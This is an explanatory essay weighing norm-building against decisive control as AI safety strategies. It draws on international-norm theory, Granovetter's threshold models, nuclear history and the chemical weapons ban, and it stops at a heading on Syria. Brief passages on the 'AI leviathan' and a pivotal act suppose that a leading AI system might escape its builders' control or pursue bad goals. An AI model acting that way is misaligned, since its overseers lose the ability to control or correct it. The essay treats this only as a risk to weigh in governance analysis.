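# Building norms or securing decisive control: two strategies for AI safety

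## What separates the two strategies?

Norm-building and decisive control are two strategies for making the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Norm-builders try to persuade a few developers and governments, and later most of them, to adopt shared rules, until careless development is rare and puts developers at a disadvantage. People who favour decisive control doubt that this will work, or work in time. They would rather see one actor or coalition become strong enough to decide for everyone how AI is developed, either by being far ahead in the technology or by controlling something every developer needs, such as advanced chips.

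Both strategies start from the same problem. Several companies, in more than one country, are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Safety work takes time, so a company that tests a model for months, or holds it back because something looks wrong, may fall behind less careful rivals. Slowing down alone also removes little of the danger, because if a careless developer loses control of a very capable system, or thieves copy it, the damage can reach everyone, including the careful developers. Governments face similar pressure. Katzke and Bullock (2024), in *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, point out that anyone able to build advanced AI has a strong reason to do so simply to keep an adversary from gaining a commanding advantage.

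### The terms

A *theory of change* is an account of the steps that should lead from an action to its intended result. A group campaigning for outside tests of AI models, for instance, has to assume that the campaign will lead to a law, that the testers will recognise a dangerous model and that somebody will then hold the model back. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the field's vocabulary, Maas proposes the wider notion of a "strategic approach", which also includes some shared assumptions about the technology and the politics, and a set of historical analogies. Norm-builders can point to weapons that most states have renounced, while the obvious analogy for decisive control is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

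Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report a generally accepted definition of a *norm* as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. One example is the rule that armies treat medical staff as neutrals, which goes back to a campaign by the Genevan banker Henry Dunant after the battle of Solferino in 1859. A norm differs from a habit because it carries a sense of "ought", so people who break it meet disapproval. Sociologists use *institution* to mean a fairly stable collection of such rules and practices, such as sovereignty, which people often speak of as if it were a single norm.

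A *frontier lead* is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival in AI capability. Its size depends a good deal on what one measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models, which anybody can download, took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap was larger for hacking skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six or seven months behind closed models. Both comparisons are between two kinds of published model, so they are only a rough guide to the lead one company or country has over another.

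The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Katzke and Bullock think the United States had such an advantage, or at least the threat of one, in the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons.

Control can also rest on a *chokepoint*, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. The Dutch company ASML occupies one. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* describes it as the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Rivals cannot easily copy these machines. According to the Washington Examiner's *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?*,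 ASML spent billions of dollars over three decades on the technology, and a single machine is about the size of a bus and costs hundreds of millions.

### Two chains of steps

For norm-building to make AI safe, its advocates must persuade enough developers or states to adopt a safety norm to form a critical mass. The others must then follow, either from conviction or to avoid being the odd one out. Somebody must also write the norm into rules clear enough to show what counts as a breach, and somebody must detect breaches and penalize them. The order can vary; Finnemore and Sikkink note that votes for women spread across the world before any international body had written them into its rules. But the process can fail at any step, and they say that many new norms never reach critical mass.

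Securing decisive control requires a shorter series of steps than building norms. The careful actor must gain the commanding position, keep it, use it well, and then either give it up or make itself accountable to others.

A decisive lead is hard to gain. In Bostrom's historical examples, which Grace summarises, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead, and he expects a decisive gap in AI mainly if progress suddenly becomes very fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in a reply to the same post that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition, before a small group can dominate anyone. He estimates that a team with a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thinks is conceivable but unlikely. His estimate is for a small team, though,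 and a large state or an alliance would start with a much larger share of the world's resources.

Keeping the position is difficult in a way peculiar to AI, because a thief can copy a trained model but not a bomb. A lead also improves safety only if its holder slows down to do safety work, which lets others catch up. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important gap between American and Chinese models is the one that would remain if American companies slowed down, not the present one. On their account, part of China's capability comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The gap during a slowdown would therefore depend partly on how well American companies had closed those routes.

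An actor that gains decisive control must then use it well. Some writers imagine a pivotal act, a single step that ends the danger from everyone else's projects, while others want only to gain time. Either way, the leader's own system must be safe, and a leader in a hurry may not have made it so. The last step is giving up the power, which matters because an actor that could stop every dangerous AI project in the world could also stop many other things. This step gets the least attention, perhaps because it is the furthest away.

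Norm-building works only if all five of its steps succeed. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), compared with about 41 per cent for four steps. Nobody knows the real odds, and the steps are not independent, because a norm that nearly everyone accepts is easier to enforce. A strategy with fewer steps is also not necessarily more likely to succeed, since a single step such as gaining a decisive advantage may be less likely than several steps of persuasion together.

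### Consent, time and half-finished work

Norm-building needs the consent of the people it restrains, or at least of those who matter most. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm's purpose would suffer without that state's support, and they find that a norm can spread widely without every critical state. But an AI norm may spread to nearly every government and still fail at its purpose if one government outside the agreement can build a system that endangers everybody.

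Control requires fewer agreements than building norms. A leading developer needs the agreement of its staff, its investors and probably its government. On chokepoints, *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how states use the hubs of global networks to put pressure on others. Only a state with physical or legal authority over a hub can do this, and it also needs suitable domestic laws and agencies. Where the hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together. For example, ASML is a Dutch firm, but it is in a business where, according to Tech Policy Press, Washington often decides who gets the technology. The targets of control do not consent, and they look for ways round it. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables, and Farrell and Newman note that Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

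The two strategies also work on different timescales. The standard example of slow persuasion is the campaign for women's suffrage. Only twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, some eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, but some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Other campaigns may move faster, but anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years cannot wait eighty years for a norm to gain momentum. A technological lead has the opposite problem, because it starts to shrink as soon as rivals notice it, and its holder has to act within months or a few years.

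Chokepoints fit neither pattern. They form slowly, and mostly by accident, as businesses look for efficiency. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, began in 1973 as a cooperative of European and American banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and its size made it hard to leave. A government can use an existing hub like this fairly quickly, but it could hardly have built one deliberately.

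The two strategies also differ in what happens if the work stops halfway. A norm that half the developers follow still restrains that half, and it gives critics a standard to hold against the others. But the developers who comply lose time to those who do not, and the least careful may take the lead. Half-finished control looks worse in most cases. A bid for dominance that falls short leaves rivals alarmed and still in the race, and the bidder has meanwhile spent its money on capability. Chokepoints are again a partial exception, since even a leaky embargo can delay a rival. How bad a failed bid would be depends on how rivals interpret it, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

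### The same split after 1945

Katzke and Bullock describe the disagreement, which is older than AI, with a term from warfare. A "theory of victory" combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it. For AI, they want an endgame in which the risk of existential catastrophe stays negligible for a very long time and humanity isn't locked into a future it would regret. The strategy must be plausible and must tell people what to do. Hoping that AI research hits an unexpected barrier fails the second requirement.

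They find two such theories in the early nuclear age. One was an international agreement to stop building nuclear weapons. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to interest President Roosevelt in an understanding with the Soviet Union, but failed after a bad meeting with Churchill, to whom Roosevelt deferred. Albert Einstein wanted a federal world government, which the Soviet bloc could join later if it refused at first.

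The other theory was an enforced monopoly. Soon after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere except among its close allies. He accepted that this might take a war or two, which he expected to be short. Russell ultimately wanted an international authority with sole power to make the bombs, much as Einstein did, but they disagreed about how to get there. In response to talk of preventive war, Einstein said that no military leader thought Russia would surrender without a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, and that even the easiest victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the victors policing the Soviet Union for generations.

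Neither theory won in the case of nuclear weapons, and the world got mutual deterrence instead. The Baruch Plan was an early proposal for world control of the weapons. Maas counts it among the failures of international control in *Advanced AI governance*, a review of research on governing advanced AI. The Soviet Union then tested its own bomb in 1949, ending the American monopoly. Katzke and Bullock do not regard mutual deterrence as security, because it works only while nuclear powers behave rationally.

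Each theory has a counterpart in AI. A moratorium would be an international agreement to halt development beyond some threshold. An "AI leviathan", Katzke and Bullock's term, is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that could stop anyone else from building a dangerous rival. The first developer to build such a system might impose the leviathan, or several might set it up by agreement. Katzke and Bullock also discuss a third idea, speeding up defensive technologies so that they stay ahead of offensive ones, which they think may work better as a complement than alone.

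The nuclear comparison is imperfect in ways that weaken the case for each strategy. AI has enormous peaceful uses, so abstaining from it would mean giving up more than abstaining from bombs would have. And a country that built the bomb did not have to worry that the bomb would escape its control, whereas the first builder of a leviathan would. Katzke and Bullock argue that the leviathan is not worth it if the chance that the first such system pursues bad goals is greater than the chance that a moratorium succeeds without one. They should instead compare the chance of bad goals with the chance that the moratorium *fails*, and even that comparison works only if the two failures are equally bad and people would want to live under a leviathan that worked. If the chance of bad goals were 30 per cent and the chance of a successful moratorium 20 per cent, their rule would reject the leviathan, although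 it would avoid disaster 70 per cent of the time and the moratorium only 20.

### Between the two

Few real actors follow only one of the two strategies. tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together even if no deal with China is possible, while keeping China from catching up. This combines shared restraint among the American companies with defence of their lead over China, and the restraint would be hard to sustain if the lead vanished.

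A treaty backed by force also lies between the two strategies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, has called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Its members would agree to the rules and would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike in a country outside the treaty. Russell's international authority would have had its own armed forces to guard the uranium. Such schemes need broad consent to get started and overwhelming strength to deal with whoever stays out, so they have some of the difficulties of both strategies.

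The best-known success in this area, the limited spread of nuclear weapons, is also a mixture. Maas attributes it to norms and treaties together with export controls, domestic politics and American efforts to hold other states back. Of 74 states that decided to build or use nuclear reactors, 69 looked capable of pursuing a bomb at some time. Ten built one, and seven more started a weapons programme but abandoned it.

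## How does a norm spread from a few states to most of them?

In an influential model, Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. During *emergence*, a few people persuade governments to accept a new standard. After a tipping point comes the *cascade*, in which governments adopt the standard quickly, largely because others already have. In the last stage, *internalisation*, officials and citizens take the standard so much for granted that they no longer argue about it.

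### From persuasion to habit

A norm's emergence depends on norm entrepreneurs, people who set out to change what others regard as proper behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very hard to explain the entrepreneurs' motives without empathy, altruism or belief in the cause. Norm entrepreneurs also face people who are content with the old rules. Henry Dunant had to win over commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war. Wording can matter a good deal. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little headway with that term, because many people think well of male circumcision. They gained much more support once they spoke of mutilation and of violence against women.

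A norm entrepreneur needs an organisation to work from. Some help to found one, as Dunant did with what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Others work inside an existing body, whose staff may filter the message. At the World Bank, many economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because nobody could quantify many of the costs and benefits.

In the cascade, governments that have adopted the norm press others to follow, using praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions or rewards. International organisations and campaigners join in. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers and publicised violations. Governments give way partly because they want legitimacy, since their own citizens judge them by what other countries think of them. They also want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. A government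 can have all these motives without believing in the norm, which helps explain why a cascade can spread a norm much faster than persuasion can.

Much of internalisation happens through professions. Doctors, lawyers and soldiers learn values along with their technical skills, and when governments hire them, policy comes to reflect those values. Repetition also helps, because people who follow a procedure for years stop thinking of it as a choice. The strongest norms are therefore hard to study, because hardly anybody mentions them.

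### Votes for women

Finnemore and Sikkink's main case is women's suffrage. National suffrage movements existed through much of the nineteenth century, and activists founded an international association in 1904. Until 1930, every country that gave women the vote did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. After that, adoption sped up, and some countries gave women the vote without any such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland came first, and the United States and Britain, both great powers, followed ten to twenty years later.

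*The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) is a statistical study of women's suffrage in 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. It finds that, over the century, whether a country gave women the vote came to depend less on national politics and organisations and more on international links.

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively propose two hypotheses about when a norm tips. First, it rarely tips before about one-third of all states have adopted it. Twenty countries were about a third of the states that existed in 1930, and a similar share supported the campaign to ban landmines shortly before that norm cascaded. Second, it matters which states adopt the norm. Some matter because the norm needs them to achieve its purpose, as the first Geneva Convention needed Britain and France, and others because their moral standing sways other states.

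Other counts of countries with women's suffrage differ. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, counts more than thirty countries where women could vote on the same terms as men by 1930, rather than twenty. Our World in Data's *Women have made major advances in politics* uses a stricter measure, the universal right to vote, and finds that women had it in only one country in six by the start of the Second World War. Depending on the definition, the norm had reached between about a sixth and about half of all countries when it is supposed to have reached its tipping point.

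Teele also shows that much of the spread happened without persuasion or peer pressure. In 28 per cent of the countries that gave women the vote, a conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform. In the largest group, 44 per cent, women gained the vote gradually after some men already had it. Teele argues that politicians in these countries supported reform when they faced tough elections and expected women to vote for them, and that a strong suffrage movement helped them judge whether women would. In Chile, for example, conservatives believed that the Catholic Church could get women to vote for them.

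Teele acknowledges that international opinion had considerable influence after the Second World War. Every new constitution since 1950 that let men vote has let women vote on the same terms, which is a very clear sign of internalisation. The suffrage case supports the last stage of the model better than the claim that imitation caused the cascade.

### Why a norm can tip at all

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter offers a simple explanation of sudden spread. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. People have thresholds because the risk of arrest falls as more people riot, and the thresholds differ because some people are bolder or angrier.

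Suppose 100 people each have a different threshold, from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, somebody still breaks the window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, with the average threshold rising only from 49.5 to 49.51. Yet a reporter would probably describe the first as a radical mob and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

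The gap can also come later. If the crowd instead lacked a person with threshold 40, the riot would stop at 40 people. Likewise, a norm that a third of the world's states have accepted may not spread to the rest.

In this crowd people join one at a time, so it has no real tipping point. A tipping point appears when many people have similar thresholds. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. The share at the next step is then

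r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the spread stops when F(r) = r. Suppose that the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, which means that about two-thirds of them lie between 15 and 35. Left alone, about one person riots. If agitators talk the ten most willing people into joining, nobody else follows, because only about seven people have thresholds of ten or less and all of them are already in. But if the agitators win over fifteen, about sixteen people have low enough thresholds, and the number then climbs to 18, 24, 48 and 99. Five more recruits turn a failure into an almost complete success.

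Granovetter modelled crowds of 100 people, each of whom would join a riot once a certain number of others had. He kept the average of these thresholds at 25 and varied the standard deviation. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted. Just above it, nearly all 100 did. Somebody who knew only the average threshold in each crowd could not have predicted the difference.

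The model can also allow for unequal influence. Suppose a person will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people are rioting. That is not enough. But if the person knows 20 of the 100, 15 of those 20 are rioting, and each friend counts double, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. This is one way to explain critical states, since a country that many others watch can move them even though it adds only one to the total. *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (Grabmeier, 2019) reports research consistent with this by Skyler Cranmer, a political scientist at Ohio State University, and colleagues. They found that one country's ratification can affect what many others do, and may even help to persuade its rivals.

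Granovetter's cascades are very fragile. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, just over half will produce at most one rioter, because somebody with a very low threshold is missing. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that this fragility depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Most of the unpredictability disappeared in their simulations when people sometimes joined a little early or late, because an early joiner can fill a gap in the thresholds. The effect was much stronger in larger groups, so it might help a norm spread more among nearly 200 states than among a handful of AI developers.

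### A laboratory test

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) deliberately created tipping points. They recruited 194 people online and randomly divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then sent in confederates who pushed a different name.

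In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, they failed to establish the new name. By the last round, only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants, on average, were using it. In the other five groups, where confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, a majority adopted the new name every time, and that majority was usually large. In one case a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

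These results fit a simple model in which people choose the name that would have earned them the most in recent rounds. The model's tipping point is 24.3 per cent in a large population if people remember about twelve rounds, the memory length that Centola and colleagues estimated from their participants. Longer memories raise the tipping point, though it stays well below half.

The experiment shows that a committed minority can overturn a convention among people with no special power or wealth. It is weak evidence about states, partly because ten small groups are a small sample. The participants also had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they did not know how large their group was or whom they were dealing with. Governments, by contrast, know each other well, differ greatly in power, and may think that their security depends on something a norm would forbid. Centola and colleagues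 accept that attachment to an old practice can create more resistance. When they added a bias towards the old convention to their model, the tipping point rose only slightly, but they do not expect the 25 per cent threshold to hold everywhere.

The incentives also differ between the naming game and a norm of restraint. Nobody in the game gains by being the last to use the old name, but a country that keeps a weapon after its rivals have given theirs up may gain more from it than before. Comparing restraint to Granovetter's riot has the same limitation, since each new rioter makes it safer for the next person to join. Restraint can cascade only if the disapproval and penalties for holding out grow faster than the advantage of doing so.

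### What the model cannot tell a campaigner

Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when one will. Researchers identified the 1930 threshold in retrospect, so a campaigner who has won over a quarter of the world's states cannot tell from the model whether success is close. The idea of critical states is more useful, at least where it concerns the norm's purpose, because a campaigner can ask in advance which countries could defeat a rule by ignoring it. States that are critical because of their moral standing are much easier to recognise afterwards.

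Another difficulty is that researchers have mostly studied norms that succeeded. According to *How Norms Die* (2014), an article on American policy towards torture and assassination, most researchers presume that norms progress towards tighter control of what states do. Without a proper list of failed norms, nobody can say how many reached a third of all states and then stalled.

Finnemore and Sikkink discuss one failure, the temperance movement. Many of the same people campaigned against alcohol and for women's suffrage, but the norm against drinking never reached its tipping point. To explain this, Finnemore and Sikkink draw on Margaret Keck and Sikkink's argument that norms spread best if they promise equal legal opportunity or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially when few steps separate the act from the harm. Consistent with this argument, norms against smoking and drinking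 became stronger once people learned about second-hand smoke and fetal alcohol syndrome. But the explanation came after the event, and Finnemore and Sikkink list many other conditions that may help a norm, such as clarity, resemblance to an accepted norm, the prestige of its first adopters, and a war or depression that discredits older ideas, so a scholar can explain almost any outcome by choosing among them.

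A state can also adopt a norm without complying with it. Finnemore and Sikkink measure a norm's strength separately from behaviour, because otherwise they could not ask whether the norm affects behaviour. They look at how governments justify their actions, since a government that feels obliged to explain an action has recognised a rule against it. Widespread signatures may therefore show that a norm is strong without showing that any government has changed its behaviour. Even countries that adopted women's suffrage did not always extend it to all women. According to the Pew Research Center, South Africa gave white women the vote in 1930 but Black women only in 1993. Australia did not enfranchise Indigenous women until 1962, six decades after other women.

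### How norms weaken

The three-stage model doesn't cover decline, but Granovetter's model can also run in reverse. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, suppose that everyone is rioting and the person with threshold 1 goes home. The person with threshold 99 now sees only 98 others and leaves, which causes the person with threshold 98 to leave, and so on until only the person with threshold 0 remains. The bell-curve crowd is much more stable. Even if three-quarters of its rioters left temporarily, the 25 or so who stayed would be enough to draw the others back. Whether a few defections bring down a norm thus depends on how many of the remaining parties would keep following it despite them.

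Whether violations weaken a norm also depends on how the violators defend them. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish arguments over how to apply a norm from arguments over whether it is valid. A government that calls torture legitimate disputes the validity of the rule against it. A government that mistreats prisoners may instead say that the treatment does not amount to torture, or that its case is an exception. It then still accepts the rule, which may even become stronger if other states condemn the treatment.

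Deitelhoff and Zimmermann use two cases to show how disputes over applying a norm differ from disputes over whether it is justified. Disputes over the responsibility to protect, the principle that states should protect populations from mass atrocities, were mostly about when and how to apply it, and these helped make the principle more definite. The argument over the whaling ban moved from how to apply it to whether it was justified, and the norm weakened. They think a norm is most likely to erode when a dispute over its validity becomes permanent. The sign of erosion is that breaches become common and the other parties no longer call them breaches.

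*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) found that what pushes a dispute in that direction differed between periods. In the contemporary cases, the outcome depended on whether people thought international institutions followed fair procedures. In the historical cases, the relative power of the challengers mattered.

Panke and Petersohn find that a norm's wording also affects whether it survives. When the challengers are stronger than the defenders and circumstances are changing, a precise norm disappears because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in a stable setting survives the same challenge. But scholars cited by Finnemore and Sikkink expect clear and specific norms to be more effective, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think precise norms cause fewer disputes over how to apply them. Precision seems to help when conditions are stable and hurt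 when they change, which is a particular problem for rules about AI.

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reject the idea of norm death almost entirely. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the one requiring states to declare war. They found that each norm had become obsolete or that states had modified or replaced it. They argue that norms can survive even widespread violations because each belongs to a larger body of rules that supports it. *How Norms Die* similarly allows that a norm can lie dormant and then return, as the American norm against torture arguably did when President Obama moved to ban cruel treatment of detainees in 2009.

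Part of this disagreement is about the word "die", which Percy and Sandholtz use only for norms that cease to exist in any form. Few norms disappear that completely. But a campaigner who wants a norm to prevent a particular harm needs it to hold when that harm is likely, and a revival years later doesn't help the people who were harmed in the meantime.

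## Why did the norm against chemical weapons take hold, and where has it failed?

Almost every government has promised never to use or keep chemical weapons, and by 2023 governments had destroyed the stockpiles they declared under the current treaty. Yet since 1925, armies have used gas in Ethiopia, China, Iran, Iraq and Syria. The long periods of restraint are also hard to interpret, because governments may have avoided gas for reasons that had little to do with the norm.

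### From The Hague to Geneva

*The development of the norm against the use of poison* (Van Courtland Moon, 2008) traces the modern norm against chemical weapons to a taboo on poison that long predates poison gas. Military manuals treated poisoning as a crime rather than a soldier's act, because it relies on treachery and the victim can't see it coming.

Governments extended this idea to gas at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899. They signed a declaration giving up "projectiles the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (quoted in NDU Press, 2020). The promise applied only in wars between countries that had made it, and it lapsed if a country that hadn't made it joined the war.

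It also covered only projectiles. Germany had the world's most advanced chemical industry. It was considering chlorine for both shells and cylinders as early as 1914, according to the Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons*. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened cylinders and let the wind carry the chlorine to the Allied trenches, so Germany could argue that it had fired no projectile. The Allies were using chlorine by September. In December Germany introduced phosgene, which Weekly, a US Army ordnance officer, describes as an estimated 18 times more powerful than chlorine. Mustard gas followed in July 1917.

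Gas killed fewer soldiers than its reputation suggests. Wounds from ordinary weapons were 10 to 12 times more likely to be fatal than gas injuries, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart came to think gas comparatively humane. But British propagandists had presented it as uniquely horrible, and their view prevailed. Most armies did not mind losing a weapon that, in the words of the official British history, "made war uncomfortable … to no purpose".

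The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and it provided for no inspections. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others joined on condition that they could retaliate with the same weapons if attacked with them, which made the Protocol little more than a promise not to use gas first. The United States signed it but did not ratify it until 1975.

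Italy had ratified the Protocol but still used mustard gas during its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935–36. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but they excluded oil, and the League lifted them soon after Italy won. Japan, which had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

### Why the armies of Europe held back

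The armies that fought in Europe between 1939 and 1945 hardly used gas against each other, although they had large stocks of it. Scholars have proposed several explanations.

The simplest explanation is fear of retaliation. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a history by Marion Girard Dorsey, notes that Allied leaders always meant to use gas only if the enemy used it first. President Roosevelt announced a policy of no first use, while his army acquired tens of thousands of tons of phosgene and mustard munitions, according to the Modern War Institute. This fits the broad pattern well. Italy and Japan gassed opponents who had no gas, while Germany and the Allies, who each faced an enemy that had it, did not use it against each other.

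But some Allied leaders were willing to consider using gas first. In 1940 Winston Churchill built up an arsenal of gas to use on German troops if they landed in England, according to AirVectors' *A History Of Chemical Warfare*. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, he asked his chiefs of staff to consider gas attacks on Germany and dismissed moral objections as absurd. They advised against it. *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), a study of Britain's chemical weapons programme, argues that scholars have not fully recognised how close the Allies came to a full-scale chemical attack. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with the declared policy of automatic retaliation.

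The political scientist Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Governments regarded all three as "unthinkable" before the Second World War, and in 1939 they wanted to keep all three within limits. The limits on submarines broke down shortly after the fighting began, and those on bombing lasted only a year. Since both sides could retaliate with submarines and bombs too, fear of retaliation cannot be the whole reason the limits on gas survived.

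Legro's own explanation, also set out in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, is military culture, the assumptions that an armed service shares about how to win wars. The British bomber force believed in bombing and the German navy believed in submarine attacks on trade, so both pressed for fewer restrictions. No army had built its plans around gas in the same way. Legro (2000) adds that the German army had no qualms about gas, but many of its newest agents were not ready for use in weapons when the war began. Early victories with conventional forces then made gas seem less necessary, and raw materials ran short.

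Legro's comparison is the best evidence in this debate, but it covers only three kinds of warfare. Military culture is also not a fully separate cause. Armies may have neglected gas because it had disappointed them in the First World War or because the public disapproved of it, and either reason would support a rival to Legro's explanation.

In *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that the disappointment with chemical weapons was justified. He explains that a modern army survives by hiding and spreading out and attacks by moving quickly, but gas works best on soldiers who stay in one place. An army that advances through gas must also wear masks and suits, which slow it down. He observes that the few countries that still use chemical weapons lack first-rate armies.

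His argument fits the fast German campaigns of 1939 to 1941, but less well where the fighting was slow. The German army spent more than two years outside Leningrad, and on the Pacific islands American troops had to attack Japanese soldiers in caves and bunkers. Gas could have been useful in both places, but neither army used it there, so something besides mobility must have held them back.

Richard Price, another political scientist, argues that the main obstacle was a taboo. During the First World War, people could still claim that gas was more humane than bayonets or shells. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he says that nobody makes that argument now. Price attributes the taboo more to history than to law, because the public never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas. He does not insist that gas is a worse way to die, and he accepts that singling it out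 has helped make "conventional" weapons seem normal.

The Second World War offers some evidence for the taboo. Roosevelt said in 1943 that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed chemical weapons, although the United States had not ratified the Protocol. But Churchill felt no such taboo, and neither did the German government, which was murdering millions of people, many of them in gas chambers. If the taboo restrained Germany at all, it did so indirectly. Disapproval between the wars may have discouraged armies from preparing for gas warfare, and it helped make first use a decision for national leaders rather than generals.

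Evidence from one war is not enough to separate these explanations cleanly. Most likely, armies expected small gains from gas and severe retaliation, and the norm had already helped to keep it out of their plans. The major armies therefore gave up little by obeying the norm, so their restraint is a limited model for giving up more useful technologies, including AI.

### Iraq and the Convention of 1993

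In the war between Iraq and Iran from 1980 to 1988, by contrast, much of the front was static, and Iran could do little to retaliate in kind. Iraq used gas extensively, and the Cato Institute notes that other countries protested little. United Nations experts confirmed in 1984 that Iranian soldiers had suffered chemical attacks, but the Security Council imposed no penalties. In 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the town of Halabja, killing thousands of Kurds.

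The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its members may not develop, make, store or use chemical weapons, and those that have any must destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that they comply. The convention has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that the Convention covers any chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. Governments therefore cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison. Industry can still use chlorine to treat water, but a country that drops it on people breaks the Convention. The Convention also lets police use tear gas on crowds but bans its use as a method of warfare.

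Verification begins with declarations. A new member must declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Members also report each year on civilian plants that handle chemicals on any of three lists. Controls are strictest for substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and lightest for chemicals that industry needs in bulk.

OPCW inspectors then routinely visit declared sites to check whether the activity there matches what was declared. They also supervise the destruction of weapons, checking what arrives at the plant and watching until nobody can use it again. Members may not dispose of the chemicals by burying them, burning them in open pits or dumping them at sea.

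Routine visits cannot find a factory that a government has hidden, so the Convention also provides for challenge inspections. Any member can request a visit to any site in another member country, declared or not, and that country has no right to refuse, though it may cover equipment unrelated to the suspicion. The OPCW's governing body, the Executive Council, can stop the visit only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. This is an unusually strong formal power, but no member used it in the Convention's first quarter-century. A government that requests an inspection risks a diplomatic quarrel and might reveal its intelligence sources, and inspectors may still find nothing.

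Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members declared, and both missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying them. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, recalls that the Convention offered no legal way to extend the deadline. After long and sometimes fierce debates, members let the two countries continue if they were more open about their progress. This spared the two countries whose cooperation mattered most from a formal finding that they had broken the treaty, and both finished the work. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) celebrates the destruction of the last declared weapons, under supervision, in July 2023.

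### Syria

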